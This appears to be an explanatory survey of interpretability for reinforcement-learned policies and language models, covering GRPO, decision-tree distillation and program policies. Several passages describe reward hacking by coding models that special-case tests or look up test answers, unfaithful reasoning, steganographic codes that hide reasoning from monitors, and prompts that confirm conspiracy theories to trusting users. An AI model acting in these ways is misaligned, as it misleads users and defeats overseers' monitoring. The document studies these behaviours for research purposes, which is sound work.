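# Interpretability of Reinforcement-Learned Policies and Language Models

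## Policies, rewards and three routes to explanation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Nobody writes the resulting strategy by hand. It is usually stored in a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training has tuned, and reading those numbers one by one reveals almost nothing about what the system will do next. Interpretability research tries to explain the strategy in a way that a person can follow and check.

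In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace recent interest in the field to a 2017 programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme began with systems that label data and later included agents that act. They want learned agents to be explainable because people struggle to verify or predict what these agents will do, and so hesitate to deploy them and cannot tell when to step in.

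### States, actions and values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. An untrained thermostat turns the heater on or off at random. After many rounds, it may settle on the sensible policy of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

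Two further quantities look ahead. The value function V(s) is the total reward the policy can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its usual rule afterwards. Suppose the heater adds 2 degrees per step, the room loses 2 degrees per step without it, three steps remain, and each reward depends on the temperature the room has just reached. From 66°F the sensible policy moves the room to 68, 70 and 68 again, so V(66) = 3. If the heater stays off for the first step, the room goes to 64, then 66, then 68, and Q(66, off) = 1. The gap between the two, here −2, is the advantage of the action: how much better or worse it does than the policy's average. (Longer tasks usually add a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks distant rewards.)

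The thermostat's policy can be written in one line that also explains it, but no such line exists for a network that reads screen pixels or pages of text.

### Language models as policies

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary question answering, the next state is just the old text plus the new token, with no input from an outside environment. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the reward usually arrives only once, after the last token, so many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action with a single score. Coding agents are closer to the classic reinforcement learning setting because they run commands and read the output.

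The thermostat's training starts from noise, whereas reinforcement learning for language starts from a base model already trained on a large amount of text. Most recipes then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the probability of each token in example answers. SFT imitates these examples and uses no reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next in the classic recipe. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because enough optimization against a learned score will lead the policy to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

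*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. This works for mathematics, where the answer is known, and for code, where tests can run. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped SFT and trained a base model with rewards only for correct final answers and a fixed layout. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not constrain the content of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

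That run used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* had proposed a year earlier. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an extra network to estimate V. GRPO drops that network, samples several answers to the same prompt, and uses their average score as the baseline. For example, a model might be prompted to fix a program that reads dates, with a test suite scoring each of its four answers.

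| Answer | What the code does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs the date reader | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Crashes | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Returns the wrong month | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Returns stored results for the dates in the tests | 1 | +1 |

The mean score is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each answer's advantage is (score − mean) / standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that advantage. The update makes the tokens of answers 1 and 4 more likely in their contexts and those of answers 2 and 3 less likely. A clipping rule removes the benefit of changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and a penalty can again keep the model close to a reference copy.

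If only answer 1 had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model than a common one. If all four had passed, every score would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* compares these methods by the source of the text and the weight each token receives. SFT uses text from a chosen dataset and gives every token a weight of 1. In GRPO the current model writes the text, and the weight can be negative. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lies between them. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this with a classification-style loss and no reinforcement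 learning. Standard DPO uses pairs that exist before training starts, so the model does not explore.

Investigators can read the fixed data used to train an SFT or DPO model, but that data does not make the outcome of training transparent. Lambert describes how DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one more steeply, and so perhaps shift probability towards text that appears in neither. With GRPO, however, the model generated the training text itself, and much of it may no longer exist in any log.

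### Why reward leaves the strategy unexplained

Answers 1 and 4 in the table received the same update because the score records only whether the tests passed, not how. Every part of an answer also receives the same score, so if answer 1 contained a false start that the model later corrected, the false start received +1 too. A rising reward curve is therefore compatible with several different policies, some of which will fail when the tests change.

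Answer 4 is a case of reward hacking, earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists the precautions its designers took against it. They hide the expected outputs, generate fresh inputs at grading time for some tasks, and alter public tests whose answers an agent could have memorised. In one task, the agent must write a program that computes the layout of web pages. A program that always prints the same common setting would get that setting right for most page elements, so the grader credits an element only when all its values are correct.

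In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often real tests accept wrong answers by asking language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently is not necessarily wrong, and for Sonnet 5.5 the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report on only 21.8% of tasks.

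Those patches came from a model that had been told to cheat. Rajan's more telling evidence comes from 873 solutions that an open coding model had trained on, all of which had passed their tests. On a case described in the task, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One added an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. No person labelled these cases, and estimates of the rate from two model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. The solutions were SFT data filtered by the tests, so they show only what a test-based reward would approve. Rajan makes no claim about what a reinforcement learning run would teach, and cites one preregistered GRPO experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

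### Three routes

A developer may want to know whether a coding model rewarded for passing tests fixes bugs or just finds ways to make the tests pass.

An intrinsically interpretable policy is understandable from its own form. The developer might let a small decision tree choose the agent's next move (open a file, edit, run the tests, submit) and read off the conditions for each. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that learn readable policies directly, in forms that include rules, trees, equations and short programs. The measure of success is simulatability, or how easily a person can work out the policy's action by following its steps. The tree can govern when the agent edits, but a network still writes the patch, which would contain the special exception.

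A post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to the trained model without changing it. For example, the developer could change the dates in the test file and sample again. If the stored results in the patch change with them, the answer depended on the test file. Other methods look inside the network, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites its activations in terms of recognisable concepts. Others train a readable model, called a surrogate, to copy the original model's choices. Milani and colleagues note that the explanation then describes the surrogate, which may behave differently from the original in situations its training didn't cover. This route overlaps slightly with intrinsic interpretability, since a developer who deploys the surrogate in place of the network has an intrinsically interpretable policy.

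A transparency objective changes training by adding a term to the reward, so that the model earns points for passing tests and further points for being easier to understand, check or predict. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a modest example. The first version of the model wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the next version the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance dropped slightly. For the coding model, a more ambitious term might reward the model when a second model, given only the reasoning, correctly predicts whether the patch will pass tests that neither model has seen. A model can hack any of these terms, as it can any other reward.

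### What an explanation covers, and what makes it good

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as "the heater is on because the room is at 65." A global explanation accounts for the whole policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise." The experiment with altered dates gives a local explanation of one patch by the coding model. A global explanation would cover whether the model habitually tailors its code to the tests, which would take many such experiments over a fair range of tasks to establish. Saulières adds a level in between, the explanation of a particular sequence of actions, which suits an agent that edits and tests for an hour before it submits.

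Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability are distinct qualities, and the distinction matters most when the model wrote the explanation itself. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour, and legible if a reader can follow it, whether or not it is true. Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that an observer can use it to predict a chosen property of the behaviour, such as whether the patch cheats.

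The familiar danger is an explanation that is legible but not faithful. For example, a model could special-case the tested path and then write a tidy paragraph about repairing the date reader. Milani and colleagues warn against methods that learn from human-written justifications to produce "plausible but not valid" accounts, because these accounts raise trust without grounds. An explanation can also be faithful but hard to read. A chain of thought that switches language mid-sentence may still contain the reasoning that leads to the answer, and a complete record of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but useless to a reader.

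Faithful reasoning can still leave out what a monitor needs. Rajan's wrong fixes include a login component that no longer checked for a secure connection. If the model had truthfully described how it got the tests to pass without mentioning the missing check, its account would have been accurate, but an observer watching for security holes would have had no warning. Conversely, a model might open the test file before every cheat and always give the same false reason. An observer who noticed this habit could predict the cheating well, even though the stated reason is unfaithful.

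Legibility and monitorability are distinct in much the same way. Clear English about the date reader may reveal nothing about the property of interest, while half-garbled notes that repeatedly mention the test's file name may be enough to detect the cheat. Monitorability is therefore defined only for a specified property and observer, and a measurement for one such pair may not hold for another.

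## Decision trees and programs as policies

A decision tree maps a state to an action through a series of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one input with a fixed number, the result determines which of two branches to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. The thermostat's rule is a tree with one test and two leaves. A program can combine if-then tests like these with arithmetic, memory and functions.

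Such policies are awkward to train with reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms adjust a network's parameters in small steps that increase the reward. A small change to a threshold in a tree usually has no effect on the tree's actions, but if the threshold crosses a state, the action there changes abruptly. A common workaround is distillation, which means training a network, fitting a tree to its behaviour, and deploying the tree instead.

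### Copying a network with VIPER

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it at work and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This is behaviour cloning, and it has a well-known weakness. The tree makes a small mistake, ends up in a state that the network never visited, and has no training example for what to do there. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, lets the student act and records what the teacher would have done in the states that the student reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built VIPER on top of it. One round goes as follows:

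1. The current policy plays several episodes, ten per round in their experiment with the video game Pong. The teacher plays in the first round and the newest tree in every later one.
2. The teacher labels each visited state with the action it would take.
3. The labelled states join a pool that holds the data from all earlier rounds.
4. VIPER draws a training set from the pool, favouring states in which a mistake is expensive.
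5. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, fits a new tree to that set. It works from the top down and picks at each node the single test that best separates the actions.

After a fixed number of rounds, 80 for Pong, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

The fourth step is what VIPER adds to DAgger. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V and Q are the teacher's values and the minimum runs over all actions. Suppose the two available actions are worth 10 and 9 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. The teacher takes the better action, so V is 10 in both. The weights are 10 − 9 = 1 and 10 − 0 = 10, and VIPER samples the second state ten times as often. In Pong, the first might be a moment when the ball is far away, and the second a moment when it is about to pass the paddle. A small tree cannot match its teacher everywhere, and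 the weights steer its few tests towards the states that decide the game. Some teachers supply only action probabilities, in which case VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

The smallest tree with a perfect score on Pong had 769 nodes when trained with VIPER and 7,967 when trained with DAgger. VIPER's advantage may not be general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sampling schemes on the standard Atari version of Pong and found that trees of equal size scored about the same. Possible reasons it gives include a teacher with poorly estimated Q values and the paper's use of tests that combine two inputs.

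### The performance bound

Write J for a policy's expected cost, which is the negative of its total reward, and T for the number of steps in an episode. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T·ε + Õ(1).

Here ε is the lowest average weighted error that any policy of the chosen kind could achieve on the states from all rounds. Õ(1) is a remainder that stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. The number of rounds must grow roughly as T².

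DAgger's bound on the student's loss includes the term u·T·ε, where T is the number of steps, ε counts all disagreements with the teacher equally, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, one bad push can lose all the remaining reward, so u is about as large as T and the bound grows with T². VIPER includes the reward lost by each error in ε as a weight, so the loss grows only linearly with T as long as the student is accurate in the critical states.

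Bastani and colleagues also construct a small task in which choosing the student policy that agrees most often with the teacher gives the wrong result. One student differs from the teacher in a single state and earns no reward, while another differs in almost every state and earns a total reward within one point of the teacher's.

The proof has two parts, and only the first carries over to trees. The first part shows that, for any student policy, the loss summed along the student's own path equals the reward it gives up relative to the teacher. The second part, which borrows from the analysis of DAgger, needs a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Such learners exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no local minima above the lowest point. A tree's loss is not convex, and VIPER instead refits CART to the pooled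 data in each round, a heuristic without that guarantee. The theorem therefore covers Q-DAgger, the idealised algorithm behind VIPER, while the evidence for the actual trees is their test scores and what one can prove about each finished tree.

### Checking a finished tree

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a list of inequalities, such as "ball position at most 12 and paddle position above 9". The states that satisfy them form a box in which the policy always takes the same action, so a claim about infinitely many states becomes a claim about a finite number of boxes. If the physics of the task is also linear within regions, "the paddle misses the ball within 40 steps" can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A solver can then determine whether any starting state makes this formula true. If none does, the policy is safe for those 40 steps; otherwise, the solver returns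 such a state as a counterexample.

Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a decision tree policy for a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree, extracted from a neural network, had 31 nodes and played perfectly in simulation. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge, the paddle oscillates and can miss. After they either added a test at the top of the tree or slightly lengthened the paddle, the solver proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses. The original network did not fail from the start where the tree failed, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others.

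They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove anything about winning it. Instead, they measured robustness, the largest change to the inputs that is guaranteed not to change the action. For a tree, this is the distance from the current state to the nearest region where the tree chooses a different action. Computing it took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a network trained on the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

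On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes scored perfectly, and a solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor its teacher was stable, which would require the system to settle at the upright position, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore distilled a different three-node tree from a classical controller, which was computed from the equations of motion rather than learned by reinforcement. They proved this tree stable by finding an energy-like quantity that shrinks along every path towards the goal. The proof holds when all four state variables start within 0.03 of zero, under a polynomial approximation of the physics.

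### Learning the readable policy directly

Distillation into a small tree can work poorly because no tree of that size can express the teacher's strategy. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show this with FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. On a 12 by 12 grid, they limited trees to three levels of tests, or eight leaves. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, the tree distilled by VIPER scored 0.19. It used leaves on the right-hand side of the grid, which the teacher often crosses but the simpler student never reaches, and had none left for avoiding the holes on the left. Their own method, which optimises a tree directly for reward, produced one that scored 0.68.

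The method uses a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises a linear objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. One group of variables records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and constraints require the agent to leave a state as often as it starts there or arrives. A second group, made up of yes-or-no variables, picks one test for every node and one action for every leaf. Further constraints force an action's frequency in a state to zero unless the tree sends that state to a leaf with that action. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

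Given two hours, the method matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 small tasks and finished the proof on seven. However, it needs a complete table of transition probabilities and rewards, and it was still well behind VIPER at the time limit on tic-tac-toe, the largest task, with 2,424 states. *SPOT* (2025), another study of tree policies, describes the general problem as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

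Training trees by gradient descent avoids the need for the table. Silva and colleagues (2020) train a soft tree, in which each node weighs several inputs and sends a state partly left and partly right. Small changes to the tree's parameters then have small effects, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train it. After training, each node is reduced to one input and a sharp threshold. The resulting tree only approximates the soft tree that earned the reward. Vos and Verwer ran this method on their tasks but left it out of their comparison because its trees did no better than random play.

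Logic rules describe a state by relations between named objects. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) represents each relation, such as "a path leads from x to y", as a table of zeros and ones, and multiplies tables to chain relations. Training adjusts weights over the relations at each step of the chain, and the most heavily weighted chain can be read as a rule. The researchers tested the method on a block-stacking task and on the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge. For the game, they supplied six locations and the relation that the key opens the door. A small network converts the chains into action values, so the extracted rules leave out part of the computation.

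Program synthesis searches a space of short programs. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the main earlier designs. PIRL trains a network and uses it to guide a local search among programs in a small purpose-built language. PROPEL alternates between improving a policy by gradient steps in a larger space and projecting it back to a program by imitation. LEAPS learns a continuous embedding space of programs and searches it for programs that earn high reward. All three restrict the policy to a language designed by hand in advance.

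### Programs written by language models

A language model can write ordinary Python, which removes that restriction. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) treats this approach as the older program search, except that a language model proposes the candidate programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses the model to mutate and recombine programs from earlier rounds. The finished program runs without the language model, so a reader can inspect everything that determines the action.

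In Ahmed and colleagues' system, the model writes a controller, sees a record of how the controller played, and revises it. One early Pong controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, stopped within 8 pixels of it, and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed and cut the tolerance to 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode, and anyone who knows the game can see why. But over 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best controller found so far in the same run, so the system keeps the best one. Its controllers beat a PPO network trained for 20 million steps on three of six Atari games and lost to it on the other three.

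For simulated robots, the language model in the same system writes a list of features, such as body posture or a timing signal, and random search fits a matrix of weights that turns the features into forces. Each feature is readable, but the movement depends on the whole matrix, which is much harder to follow. Readable code also does not ensure that the policy does the intended task. For example, the humanoid controller received a return of 473, mainly from a bonus for staying upright, but its typical run ended 0.44 metres behind the start.

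In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the environment's source code, including its reward function. The agent's programs beat the standard model-free reinforcement learning algorithm on 15 of 16 tasks that allowed practice. In the program for one battle from the strategy game StarCraft, a ranged unit retreats when an enemy melee fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the ranged unit has just attacked. The melee units all rank targets by the same formula, so they converge on one enemy without communicating. On a simple navigation task, the agent needed 1,789 steps of practice, compared with 400,000 for the best learning algorithm, though it had already learned how the environment works from the source code.

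This approach can produce programs that a person could not work through by hand. When asked to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from ten recorded runs, the agent wrote a kernel regression, a formula that blends recorded actions according to how closely each recorded state resembles the current one. The program is valid Python, but it draws on 10,000 recorded steps. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs by gradient methods, notes in its limitations that no one has yet verified whether its programs improve interpretability.

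### When a tree is too big to read

A person may be able to simulate a policy's action in one state without being able to follow the whole policy. The 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. If it were perfectly balanced, one decision would take only about nine comparisons, but a reader would have to keep all 385 paths in mind to know what the policy does in general. Kohler and colleagues therefore call VIPER's deep trees explainable, since one can always list the tests behind an action, but not interpretable in the sense of simulatability. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents in *MAVIPER* and capped their trees at six levels for this reason.

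Because studies with human readers are expensive, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two substitute measurements in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. The time a policy takes to compute one action represents the effort of working out a decision, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. They first "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python with each multiplication and comparison spelled out, because a network can otherwise look simple when a software library does its arithmetic in bulk.

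They applied this to policies from about 40,000 distillation runs, of which some 35,000 were on classic control exercises and only about 400 on Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, trees, trees with tests on combinations of inputs, and small networks. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No class was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, and a tree did on Pong. The measurements agree with earlier user studies on broad points, such as small trees being easier to read than large ones, but no person read these policies.

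Neither measurement reflects whether the inputs are meaningful. A reader can make sense of a test on the ball's height but would learn almost nothing from a test on one pixel's brightness, however short the tree. The Atari trees therefore use lists of object positions, which in Kohler and colleagues' studies come from the game's memory. Elsewhere, a neural network may have to extract the objects from the image, and the readable policy then depends on an unreadable network. The list can also omit essential information. Kohler and colleagues give the example of Seaquest, a submarine game in which no policy can learn to surface in time if the inputs leave out the oxygen level.

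The choice of variables also affects a tree's size. Checking whether the ball is above the paddle requires comparing two inputs, and a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of thresholds. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 system, INTERPRETER, allows tests on the difference between two inputs. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, while none of the single-input trees came close.

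People can correct policies that are short programs written with meaningful variables. INTERPRETER's Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. In normal play the opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are almost interchangeable, but the policy fails when the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. The researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, and the program then worked in both versions of the game. In Seaquest, where the reward ignores rescued divers, they added one line that sends the submarine to the surface once it has a diver aboard. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In a survey, 19 machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy above those of three rival methods for interpretability and trust, though people outside the field might rate it differently.

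### What readability costs

On small problems, a policy usually doesn't have to perform worse to be readable, though researchers often assume it does. Vos and Verwer's trees, with only seven tests each, came close to the best possible policy on 8 of their 13 tasks. On FrozenLake, part of the performance loss that seemed to come from making the policy readable came from imitating an unsuitable teacher.

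Results on larger tasks are mixed. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared average rewards before pruning.

| Task | Tree | Teacher network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

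The tree nearly matched its teacher on CartPole but fell far short on HalfCheetah. On LunarLander it did better than its teacher, which Ringer and Tokic suggest may have overfitted. That teacher was also weak, scoring below the 200 usually required to solve the task. Both large losses were on running or walking robots. A leaf normally outputs one fixed value, so a tree approximates smoothly varying forces in steps, and finer steps need more leaves. Bastani and colleagues had come within about 4% of a slower HalfCheetah teacher, but their tree had 9,757 nodes.

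Even 1,024 leaves are too many to read. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method counts how often each node is visited, removes the least-visited nodes in batches, and replays the task. It keeps a cut only if the reward stays above a floor, because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the full tree scored 237 and a pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206, compared with 262 for the teacher. The score did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. A tree with 116 leaves scored only 138, and individual episodes varied widely. Much of the original tree was therefore unnecessary, but the result depends on where the pruning stops. Ringer and Tokic also warn that leaf count is an imperfect guide to how understandable a tree is, since a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to follow than a smaller one without them.

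Programs written by language models show a similar divide between tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that, when the agent had only recorded data and the source code, the programs scored an average of 177 on mazes, against 62 for the best competing method. On running and walking robots they averaged 59.9, against 80.6 for CQL, a reinforcement learning algorithm for recorded data. A programmer can describe a route through a maze, but staying balanced at speed takes many small corrections that are hard to state as rules.

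In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 evaluation, the number of inputs was the strongest predictor of a policy's readability by both measures. Relatively readable policies could solve Pong, which has 20 input variables in their version, but no distilled policy of any class solved Seaquest, which has 180. A language model starts from a long passage of text, with no ready-made list of variables to test.

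## Language models built so that their reasoning can be read

VIPER could in principle run on a language model, but no one could read the resulting tree. Models in Meta's open Llama 3.1 family choose among about 128,000 tokens, and a tree needs at least one leaf for every token it can output. The smallest such tree would have about 125 times as many leaves as the largest in Ringer and Tokic's experiments, and it could output each token in only one kind of context.

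Choosing the tree's tests would be even harder. A threshold is useful when an input always means the same thing, as the ball's height does in Pong. But the 57th token may be a name in one prompt and a bracket in the next, and an extra word at the start shifts every later token. Even passages of 100 tokens allow more than 10^500 states. The tree could test the network's internal features instead of raw tokens, but it would then depend on an unreadable network, as a tree that tests objects extracted from images does.

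Researchers have therefore kept the network and tried to put what training adds into one readable part of the system. That part may be the reasoning text, the prompt, or a set of components inside the network.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

An ordinary reasoning model can still see the question when it answers, so it can ignore the chain of thought it has just written. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the question before the model answers. The two designs factorise the probability of a response differently:

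Ordinary: p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

Markovian: p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | reasoning)

The name comes from Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the present state. Here the state is the reasoning text, which has a fixed maximum length. The same network writes the reasoning and then predicts the answer from it.

The reward measures how much the reasoning helps with that prediction:

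R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the original, and reasoning′ is what the frozen copy writes for the same question. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.05, or about 2.3. Viteri and colleagues call this quantity informativeness. (Mutual-information rewards have a similar aim but leave the model free to look back at the question.)

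Training follows the pattern of GRPO, with several chains of thought for each question. These chains share one frozen baseline, so it cancels out of the advantages and only provides a scale for measuring progress. The update also trains the network to better predict the answer from a given chain, and a penalty discourages reasoning to which the original model assigns low probability.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The unrestricted model in the last column had the same training but had access to the question when it answered.

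| Task | Before training | Markovian | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The restriction lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. The trained model's gains over the original also overstate how much its reasoning improved. The original model's MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of the improvement came from learning to give a usable answer. In one GSM8K example, the original model used up its 100 tokens after only setting up an equation, whereas the trained model finished the calculation. On GSM8K, two simpler training algorithms with the same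 restriction reached 61.6% and 62.2%, so the choice of algorithm may explain much of the gap there. Results also varied between models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0% to 0.5% on the long sums.

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning by deleting tokens from it, cutting off its beginning or end, and replacing digits or other characters, at severities from 20% to 100%. Averaged over these kinds of damage, the Markovian model lost 25.0 points more accuracy than the unrestricted one on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the long sums, it lost 1.5 points less, because the unrestricted model relied on its running totals just as heavily.

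Some of this difference follows from the design, because a model that receives only the reasoning has nothing to work from when the reasoning is removed, while the other model still has the question. The tests show that the text carries information needed for the answer, but they cannot show that a person would understand how it does so.

A model could satisfy the reward with a private code that hides the answer or the question in odd word choices, which is called steganography. Viteri and colleagues argue that the penalty for improbable text discourages such codes and that the length limit leaves little room for them. They also argue that on hard problems the model cannot work out the answer while reading the question, so it has to use the reasoning tokens to do so. They tested whether other models could use Llama's GSM8K reasoning. As Llama's training progressed, its reasoning became more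 useful to Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that they consider unable to decode a sophisticated code.

The transfer to GPT-2 is good evidence that the reasoning is not written in an elaborate code shared only by copies of Llama. It is weaker evidence that the written steps produced the answer, because text that states the answer helps any reader, even if the steps before it are a rationalisation. The length limit does not stop the model from stating the answer in its reasoning, since the answers in these tasks are short enough to fit. The argument from difficulty is less convincing for multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer from memory. Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could work out an answer first and justify it afterwards, and they do not claim that its reasoning is fully faithful. They have not yet tested the reasoning on human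 readers.

### Storing the strategy in a prompt

Prompt optimisation leaves the network's weights alone and improves its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Whatever the process learns has to fit into those instructions. GEPA, one such method, uses a language model to do the rewriting:

1. The frozen model attempts a batch of tasks with the current prompt, and the reward function scores the attempts.
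2. A language model reads the attempts and their scores, works out what earned reward, and writes a revised prompt.
3. The frozen model tries again with the revision, which GEPA keeps if the score improves.
4. GEPA picks another prompt from the pool of successful ones and repeats the process. The pool includes prompts that do best on only some of the tasks.

Researchers have compared GEPA with reinforcement learning in three environments with deliberately exploitable rewards. In one, half of the exam questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned more reward for following it. In another, simulated users described dubious beliefs, and the model earned reward for agreeing with users whose history showed they trusted AI advice. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work. A grader read the criticism, so the model scored better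 if it admitted no faults.

Many of the optimised prompts described the exploit explicitly. One prompt for the simulated users contained instructions to check the user's history for trust or scepticism, then confirm the conspiracy theory for a believer and debunk it for a sceptic. A developer who read it would see both the strategy and the flaw in the reward. Across all three environments, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described it. Models that had learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought. This comparison favours the prompts, because the researchers chose tasks in which a model can cheat without reasoning about it in writing.

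A readable strategy is also easier to edit. When a language model removed the exploitative instructions from the prompt and kept the rest, cheating fell and performance on the intended task generally improved. Sometimes the edit left behind an innocuous-looking phrase that still caused some cheating, so reading a prompt does not always reveal its effect on the network.

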